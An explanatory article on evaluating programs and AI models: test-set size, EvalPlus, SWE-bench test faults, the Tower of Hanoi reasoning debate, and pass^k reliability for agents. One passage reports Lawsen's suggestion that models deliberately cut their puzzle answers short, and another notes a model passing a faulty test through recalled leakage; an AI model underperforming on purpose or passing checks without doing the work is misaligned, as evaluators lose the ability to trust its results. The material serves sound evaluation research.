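The idea doesn't have to be very accurate. In another simulation, Hamlet and Taylor gave a program 24 classes that random inputs seldom reached. Partition testing was clearly better if each of these classes had at least a 1 in 100 chance of being completely broken, but random testing was better if the chance was 1 in 1,000. They recommended "suspicion testing", with extra tests for parts of the program that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the project, or that made one of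 the designers uneasy. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier criticism of partition testing was incorrect.

All these comparisons concern the chance of finding a failure. A tester who finds none can use the rule of three. Hamlet and Taylor do the same calculation for 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6. One successful test in each of 100 classes then supports only the claim that the program fails less than about one time in 25. A claim of less than one failure in a million uses requires about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from the usage distribution, which software engineers call the "operational profile". Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, explain that random tests should ideally follow this profile. Chen and colleagues point out that for new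 software it is often unknown.

Unlike testers of a photo app, testers of programs can sometimes prove what the code will do. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that takes advantage of this. For one safety monitor, the tool proves that no input below 50 can cause a failure, and these inputs make up 99.43% of use. It then draws random tests only from the remaining 0.57%, which ordinary random testing would reach about once in 176 draws. On programs like this, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary random testing to reach the same precision.

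### From ten tests to 764

People who test code-writing models usually require a program to pass every hidden test. One widely used benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems. The model gets the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that a solution counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests for its problem.

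Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that HumanEval had too few tests. It had 9.6 per problem on average, and half the problems had seven or fewer. One problem is to find the common elements of two lists and return them sorted, without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on all of HumanEval's tests, so the program passed.

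To find mistakes like this, they built a system called EvalPlus, which works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the problem's reference solution and a few existing tests, and suggests difficult inputs.
2. A program makes many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a text.
3. It discards inputs that the problem doesn't allow, such as a negative number where only positive ones make sense.
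4. It runs the model's solution and the reference solution on each remaining input, and fails the model's solution if the results differ.

This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured pass@k was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set. The original tests had therefore inflated some models' scores more than others.

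The fourth step uses a reference solution as the answer key because working out 764 answers by hand for each problem is impractical. But Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong. They also warned that many problem descriptions are vague, so a model may reasonably interpret a problem differently from the person who wrote the tests. Adding tests for unusual inputs can make this worse, because descriptions tend to leave them out.

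The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a smaller version, with an average of 16.1 tests per problem, that was almost as good as the full one at catching wrong programs. They picked tests that reached different parts of the code, detected bugs planted in the reference solution, or caught wrong programs that models had written. When they evaluated a model, they did not use that model's wrong programs to choose the tests. This avoids the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found when a model helped filter the data it was tested on.

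The extra tests do not measure how often the programs would fail in ordinary use. A program that gets one strange input wrong and the other 763 right is scored as incorrect, just like one that never works. This scoring makes sense if the claim being tested is an "always" claim, that the function is right on every allowed input.

### Letting rivals write the tests

Programming contests make the same demand, and on the website Codeforces, contestants help enforce it. A submitted program first runs on a limited set of tests, called pretests. In the classic format, contestants who have passed the pretests for a problem can lock their solution, after which they can no longer change it but can read the solutions of rivals in the same group. A contestant who spots a mistake can submit an input that should trigger it, called a "hack". For example, the input might produce a number too large for the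 program to store, or make a slow program exceed the time limit.

The website checks that the input is within the limits stated in the problem, and uses the organisers' solution to judge the rival's answer. The attacker gains 100 points for a successful hack and loses 50 for an unsuccessful one, so an attack is worth trying if its chance of success is more than one in three. The organisers usually add successful hacks to the final tests, which they run on everyone's program after the contest. One successful hack can then cause hundreds of other solutions with the same mistake to fail.

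This is adversarial selection, but it doesn't distort the result as it distorts a percentage score, because the contestant claimed that the program is always correct. False fails should be rare because the input has to obey published limits and the organisers' solution is usually correct. False passes remain possible, since a faulty program can pass if nobody thinks of an input that would break it.

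### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-bench* (2023) tests models on larger programs. On GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared code, users report bugs and ask for features in "issues", and programmers propose changes in "pull requests". *SWE-bench* started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with suitable tests. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

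Each task has two kinds of hidden test. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the human programmer's fix. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, and check that nothing else has broken. A patch must pass every test. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix counts as a failure, just like a patch that damages the program or no patch at all.

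The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may miss mistakes that the programmers didn't make. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) summarises several attempts to measure this. One of them, SWE-ABS, adds tests for parts of the code that the original tests don't reach. It also generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. Researchers applied it to the 30 best sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks that experts had checked. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 sets of results changed rank. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since a generated test can be too strict.

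PatchDiff searches for inputs on which a model's patch and the human fix behave differently. A difference is a mistake only if the issue rules out what the model's patch does.

Some requirements are hard to check by running the program. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, includes tasks in which an agent has to reorganise code without changing what it does. The paper reports that every model would pass 60–80% of these tasks if only the tests counted. Scores were much lower when a language model also checked the code against a list of requirements, such as removing definitions that were no longer needed. Code that works but still contains those definitions passes the tests, although the agent has done only part of the job.

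### Correct patches that fail

A single input can expose a wrong patch that passes the tests. It is harder to show that a patch that fails the tests is correct, because someone has to compare the patch and the tests with an issue written in ordinary English.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of fixing the problem. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for things the description hadn't asked for. A further 5.1% had other faults.

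One task was to add support for type labels to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The human programmer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests imported it by name. The issue didn't mention that name, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because its helper was called something else. Such a test fails before the fix only because it can't run. *SWE-Factory* (2025) concludes that tasks with this pattern are unsuitable for benchmarks because they can underestimate a model's ability.

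A task about a mathematical function had tests that were too broad. The original pull request fixed three issues, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed. Flawed tasks are overrepresented in such a selection for the same reason that wrong answer keys are. The reviewers found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500. They would probably have found some among the other 362 too, though fewer, since o3 solved those consistently.

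If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. This leakage helped it pass the faulty test, which a model that hadn't seen the later version could fail even with a correct patch.

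OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

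These figures combine both kinds of error. Most of the categories cover tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require, and these faults can cause false fails. But some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they called broken. At most 69 of these were broken mainly because their tests checked too little. The model passed at least 36 others despite an overly strict test or a poor description, whether because it guessed well, because of leakage, or because the fault was less serious than the engineers thought.

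Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that were too strict. They gave two language models the issue and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task if both answers were no. On tasks where they already had good evidence of whether the tests were too strict, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the rest. It flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

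| Benchmark | Reviewers | Tasks covered | Judged faulty | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | six or more engineers per task | 138 hard tasks of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 | mainly false fails |
| SWE-bench Verified | two language models | all 500 | 23% | false fails only |
| SWE-bench Pro | AI agents and a researcher | 731, of which 286 in depth | 27.4% of the 731 | both |
| SWE-bench Pro | five engineers per task | the same | 34.1% of the 731 | both |
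| SWE-bench Pro | two language models | all 731 | 35% | false fails only |

On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best sets of results solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that the tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each set of results, or up to 12 percentage points.

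But loosening a test can let wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. So some of the 61% are probably wrong patches, and 12 points may be too large a correction. The difference between 61% and 29% still suggests that many of the patches on flagged tasks failed because of the tests.

### Twenty tests and one mistake

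An all-or-nothing rule makes a benchmark very sensitive to faulty tests. Suppose each task has 20 tests, and each test has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct solution because of a detail the instructions left open. If these faults are independent, a correct solution passes all 20 tests with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, and fails the task about 18% of the time. The table compares this with a threshold rule that allows one failed test.

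| Chance that one test is faulty | Correct solution fails if all 20 must pass | Correct solution fails if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |

If tasks in SWE-bench Pro had 20 tests each, close to the average of 18 for the reorganising tasks in *SWE Atlas*, faults in 1.8% of the tests, spread at random, would be enough to spoil 30% of the tasks. In practice, faults cluster, so the same number of faulty tests may spoil fewer tasks. For example, a test file that imports `get_annotation` by name fails as a whole. With 764 tests per problem, a correct program would fail 53% of the time even if each test had only a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing it, so EvalPlus has to check which inputs the problem allows.

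Allowing one failure can let wrong programs pass, although it seems to solve most of this problem. If a bug has a 20% chance of showing up in each test, independently, a program with that bug passes all 20 tests about 1% of the time and at least 19 of them about 7% of the time. That may be acceptable, but in SWE-bench the tests serve different purposes. Suppose one test checks for the reported bug and 19 check that everything else still works. An empty patch, which changes nothing, fails the first test and passes the other 19, so a rule that allows one failure would accept it.

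Scoring by the share of tests passed has the same weakness. The empty patch would get 95%, while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks two other features would get only 90%, although some users might prefer it. A program can also score well while ignoring its input. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the tests are random whole numbers below a million. A program that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time, because only about 8% of those numbers are prime. Most test suites aren't random samples, so the share of tests passed doesn't estimate the program's overall success rate.

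The share of tests passed contains information that the all-or-nothing rule discards, since a program that passes 19 of 20 varied tests may need only a small repair. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, keeps some of this information by dividing the tests into groups. Each task is worth 100 points, which the organisers split among several "subtasks", usually with smaller inputs or simplifying conditions. For example, a task about finding the shortest route between two towns might offer 20 points for maps with up to 100 towns, 30 for larger maps without loops, and 50 for any map with up to 200,000 towns. In most tasks, contestants get the points for a subtask only if their program passes every test in it.

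A slow but correct program might get 20 points here, because it works on every small map and runs out of time on the others. Those 20 points are evidence that the program is correct on small maps, whereas a program that merely passed 20% of the tests could be wrong on maps of every size. In the prime number task, the program that always answers "no" would score zero as long as every subtask included at least one prime. A correct program that failed a faulty test would lose the points for one subtask instead of the whole task, unless the organisers had reused that test in the harder subtasks.

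## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles that can be made longer without limit

Programming contests often award separate points for small and large inputs. When one number sets the size of a case, a tester can choose cases by size instead of drawing them at random or searching for failures. The tester starts with the smallest case, increases the size one step at a time, and records where the system stops succeeding. Researchers at Apple did this with four puzzles in 2025, and their results started an argument about whether AI models had failed to reason or had only made a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves.

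### One more disk, twice the moves

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must go to the middle peg, and afterwards they must go back on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

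*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *T*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved in 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. The same method works for any number of disks, so a longer puzzle requires no new idea.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides in (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

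The researchers mainly tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their working at length before they answer. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. A program carried out the moves one by one. It accepted solutions longer than necessary but failed any attempt that contained an illegal move.

Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time and with eight disks (255 moves) almost never. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on each puzzle beyond some size. Near that size the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack problem-solving skills that generalise.

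### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) made two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus. The first was that a full solution could exceed the models' output limit. Apple limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution 82,000. Any model would therefore have failed at thirteen disks under these rules, even if its method was correct.

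Most models failed before nine disks, even though the nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggested that they were deliberately cutting their answers short, and cited an output that included a note about stopping to avoid getting too long. He also asked four models for a program that solves fifteen disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he says he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reject tests of this kind because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

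His second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people. Apple scored these cases as failures, so no answer could earn credit, not even a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than twelve disks or with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusions because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. They also noted that the first illegal move usually came around move 100 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 with eight. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a short list of legal moves, so the output limit doesn't explain these failures.

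Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answers was at most part of the problem. But when they used only solvable river crossings, the model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. Testers therefore can't assume that making a puzzle larger always makes it harder.

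### How a steady error rate produces a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake. It then solves a puzzle with *n* disks with probability *p*^(2^*n* − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
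| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk. A graph of success against the number of disks drops steeply, even though the chance of a mistake on any given move stays the same.

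Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *s* at 50%, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time can make 69 moves, and one that gets each move right 99.9% of the time can make 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows ten times as many moves but only about three more disks, so counting in disks can make a large improvement look small.

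The all-or-nothing rule also hides differences between models that fail. On ten disks, a model that gets 99.5% of its moves right has an 86% chance of failing all 25 attempts, in which case it gets the same score as a model that can't make the first move. Recording where the first mistake occurs would distinguish the two models.

The share of legal moves is a poor basis for partial credit, because a program that moves the smallest disk back and forth forever would get full marks without ever solving the puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of a model take turns, most of the runs looped without breaking a rule. A better measure is how often the model picks the right next move from a correct position.

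### Slips or a missing method

A steady error rate explains some of the results from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They found it surprising that a model sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. If the model had a 1% chance of error at each move, 39% of runs would fail within 50 moves and 37% would get past 100, whatever the number of disks, so single runs should often look inconsistent in this way.

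DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks 18.2% of the time, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Nine disks take about twice as many moves as eight, so if the chance of error per move stayed the same, the model would solve nine disks about 3% of the time. At that rate, all 25 attempts would fail more than 40% of the time.

The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, which they took as evidence that random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the collapse. But the most likely token can be wrong, so the test doesn't rule out small errors in general as the cause.

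Still, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit all the results. If Claude's near-perfect record at five disks means 95%, it should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time. It almost never did, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a failure of reasoning. They numbered ten disks in a random order, so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. They propose that small errors build up in the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, and that the output goes wrong only when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the amount of noise and *q* for the number of ways to go wrong. If *q* is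 2, the chance of getting *c* moves right is

1 − e^(−1/(*rc*^2)).

Suppose the threshold curve and the constant-rate curve both pass through 50% at 100 moves. The constant-rate curve then gives 81% at five disks and 17% at eight, while the threshold curve gives 99.9% and 10%, which is closer to what Apple saw.

The formula fitted most of the eight kinds of task that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but a good fit doesn't prove the mechanism is right. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one method, the formula fitted again.

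Sinha and colleagues also separated knowing a method from carrying it out. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a series of words whose numbers the model had to add to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but fewer than half of its runs were error-free after 15 words, and its mistakes became more frequent over time. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Models did worse on the next word when more of the earlier answers were wrong, but models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. In a version with all the words in one request, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, or roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

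Success rates at different lengths can't show on their own whether mistakes become more or less frequent during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, with task length measured by the time a person would need. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord now thinks that the rate probably falls as a task goes on, but the paper points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same success rates. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% error rate per step and half have 0.01%. After 300 steps, most of the hard runs have failed, so the average error rate among the remaining runs has dropped from 0.5% to 0.06%, though the rate for each kind of task has stayed the same. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations.

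Repeated runs would also help testers tell slips from a wrong method in these puzzles, because slips should occur at different moves each time, while a model with the wrong method should keep failing at the same kind of move. Testers can also start a model from a correct position in the middle of a solution. If it finds the next move as often with twenty disks as with five, it can apply the method at any size. *LEAD* (2026) has models write down both the move and the resulting position, so testers can tell whether a model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks.

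River Crossing provides the best evidence in Apple's study that models fail for reasons other than slips. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the constant-rate formula to the same four puzzles and predicts that success should fall fastest in Tower of Hanoi, where the number of moves grows fastest. Claude could make a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move in River Crossing with three pairs, so length can't have caused its difficulty with River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the difficulty was a limit of particular models.

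### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle right. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do long reasoning, inside a system called MAKER:

1. Each request asks for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position that results.
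2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes into the next request.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

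Suppose *p* is 99.9%. With a single vote per move, the chance of solving twenty disks is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. During the full solution, a few moves were much harder to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

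When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move hardly changed. This suggests that long Hanoi puzzles are hard for these models because mistakes add up over many moves, at least when someone supplies the strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at around eight disks while working a few moves at a time, but it had no voting system. The Apple prompt that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues adapted also gives the rules without a strategy.

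MAKER's result therefore shows that a model can solve the puzzle when it has a strategy and a voting system, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy. The result also comes from one complete solution. If we treat the moves as independent, the rule of three puts the error rate after voting below about three in a million for this puzzle. Votes would be harder to count in the many other jobs that don't divide into steps with one right answer each.

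### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, criticise tests like Apple's for changing a problem's difficulty and length together. They kept both the same and changed only the numbers in the problem "Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

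They wrote four versions with numbers no higher than seven, and ran each at least 30 times for every combination of model and prompt. In 60 runs of each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Changing the instructions made little difference. The models could read the numbers and add them, since they had no such trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total (also *M* + 1).

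Random slips can't explain such a gap between problems of the same length and difficulty. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average, but their results still varied a lot between versions. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may perform differently. Leakage could also hide the weakness. Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data from these problems took it from zero to strong results on all the versions.

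A tester who tried only the version of the puzzle that GPT-4 does best on would conclude that it can solve this kind of problem, and would conclude the opposite after trying only the version it does worst on.

If both numbers are between one and seven, there are 49 versions. Suppose a model always solves 25 of them and never solves the other 24. Someone who picks one version and runs it 60 times will report either 100% or 0%. Someone who picks four versions at random still has an 11% chance of seeing the model pass all four or fail all four. Running each of the 49 versions once would give the correct figure of 51%, with fewer runs than the first tester used.

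## Agents that must succeed on every repeat of a task

GPT-4 solved one version of the puzzle about Alice's brother almost every time and another almost never. AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a shop's order system, are often less predictable, and may complete a task on Monday but fail the identical task on Tuesday. Someone who relies on an agent for a daily job needs to know both its average success rate and pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

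### Why the same task can go right and wrong

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness and may write thousands of them during a task. In one run it might search for a customer by email address and find two orders, and in another it might ask for the order number and find one. Each step affects what information the agent has for the next, so a small difference near the start can change the outcome.

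*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* looked for other causes, using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so it had mixed results on roughly 42%.

The researchers then made three smaller models always choose the most likely next token. Two became more consistent and the third less so, but all three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. One of them, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of its runs but completed only 18.0% of the tasks in all three runs. The remaining inconsistency may come from the computer itself, because a window that opens a moment later gives the agent a different screenshot. In another test, cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all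 three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Vague instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring program would check, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. In some of the earlier failures, the agent had probably interpreted the instructions reasonably but the scoring program rejected the result, as SWE-bench's tests rejected some correct patches. In another experiment, a simulated user explained each failure and let the agent try again up to five times. This raised the figure for Kimi 2.5 from 35.7% to 63.4%, but it would help in practice only if someone notices each failure and can undo the damage.

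Real users also word the same request in different ways. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) reworded 20 tasks such as booking a meeting, added irrelevant details and had the user correct a mistake midway. The success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The model is old and each setting had only two runs, but a tester who repeats a request word for word would miss this kind of failure.

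### Customer service in tau-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench*, which has 115 tasks for an online shop, including the water bottle task, and 50 for an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy that limits what it may do for a customer. A second language model plays the customer. It improvises the wording from a description of what the customer wants, so the conversation differs slightly on each run.

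Scoring relies mainly on the final state of the database, so the agent can look things up in any order, and nobody has to judge whether the conversation went well. This method misses mistakes that leave no trace in the database. An agent that cancels the right order without first asking the customer to confirm would still pass, even if the policy requires it to ask.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Models have improved a lot since then, and the benchmark has had two successors. The first, in 2025, added a telecom company whose customers can also use tools.

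### Estimating both measures from the same runs

A tester can estimate pass^3 better by running a task more than three times and calculating the fraction of all possible groups of three runs in which every run succeeded. Running the task only three times gives a single yes or no.

Suppose *c* out of *n* runs succeeded. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the runs. C(*c*, *k*) of these choices contain only successes, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The estimates are the share of choices with no failure and the share with at least one success:

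pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three runs must include a success. Three new attempts could still all fail, which would happen about once in 125 times if the true success rate were 80%.

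A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*, which here gives 0.8^3, or 51%. This estimate is too high on average. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, so that its pass^2 is 25%, and a tester runs the task twice. There is a 25% chance that both runs succeed, in which case the simple method gives 100%, and a 50% chance that exactly one succeeds, in which case it gives 25%. It gives zero if both fail, so its estimates average 37.5%. The formula with combinations gives 100% if both runs succeed and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that the simple method in effect counts the same run more than once, as if it were a new attempt.

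### Equal averages, unequal reliability

As with *DMAIC-Bench*, testers have to apply these formulas to each task and then average the results, because two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in pass^k.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every task in their benchmark, Thinkingbox, twenty times. The 507 tasks come from five kinds of business, including a car insurer and the internal IT desk of an online bank. The table shows how many tasks each model solved every time, sometimes or never.

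| Model | Average success rate | Solved 20 times out of 20 | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra solved 46% of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 solved 13%. Estimating these rates by raising the averages to the twentieth power would give about 0.002% for both models, which is too low by a factor of thousands and hides the difference between them.

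The difference matters to someone who tries out an agent once before relying on it. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a run, there was a 78% chance that the task was one it solved all twenty times. For Kimi-K3 the chance was 23%. But Kimi-K3 could be the better choice for work that someone checks and can easily redo, because it solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved must have been solvable rather than broken.

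For most models, Li and colleagues report a somewhat higher pass^20 than these counts give, because they use the simpler method. They chose it because the other formula gives zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't distinguish between weak models on hard tasks. Under the simpler method, a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 36% of a success, and partial credit like this raises Kimi-K3's score from 13.4% to 17.6%. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks it solved every time, so it may not be comparable with the others.

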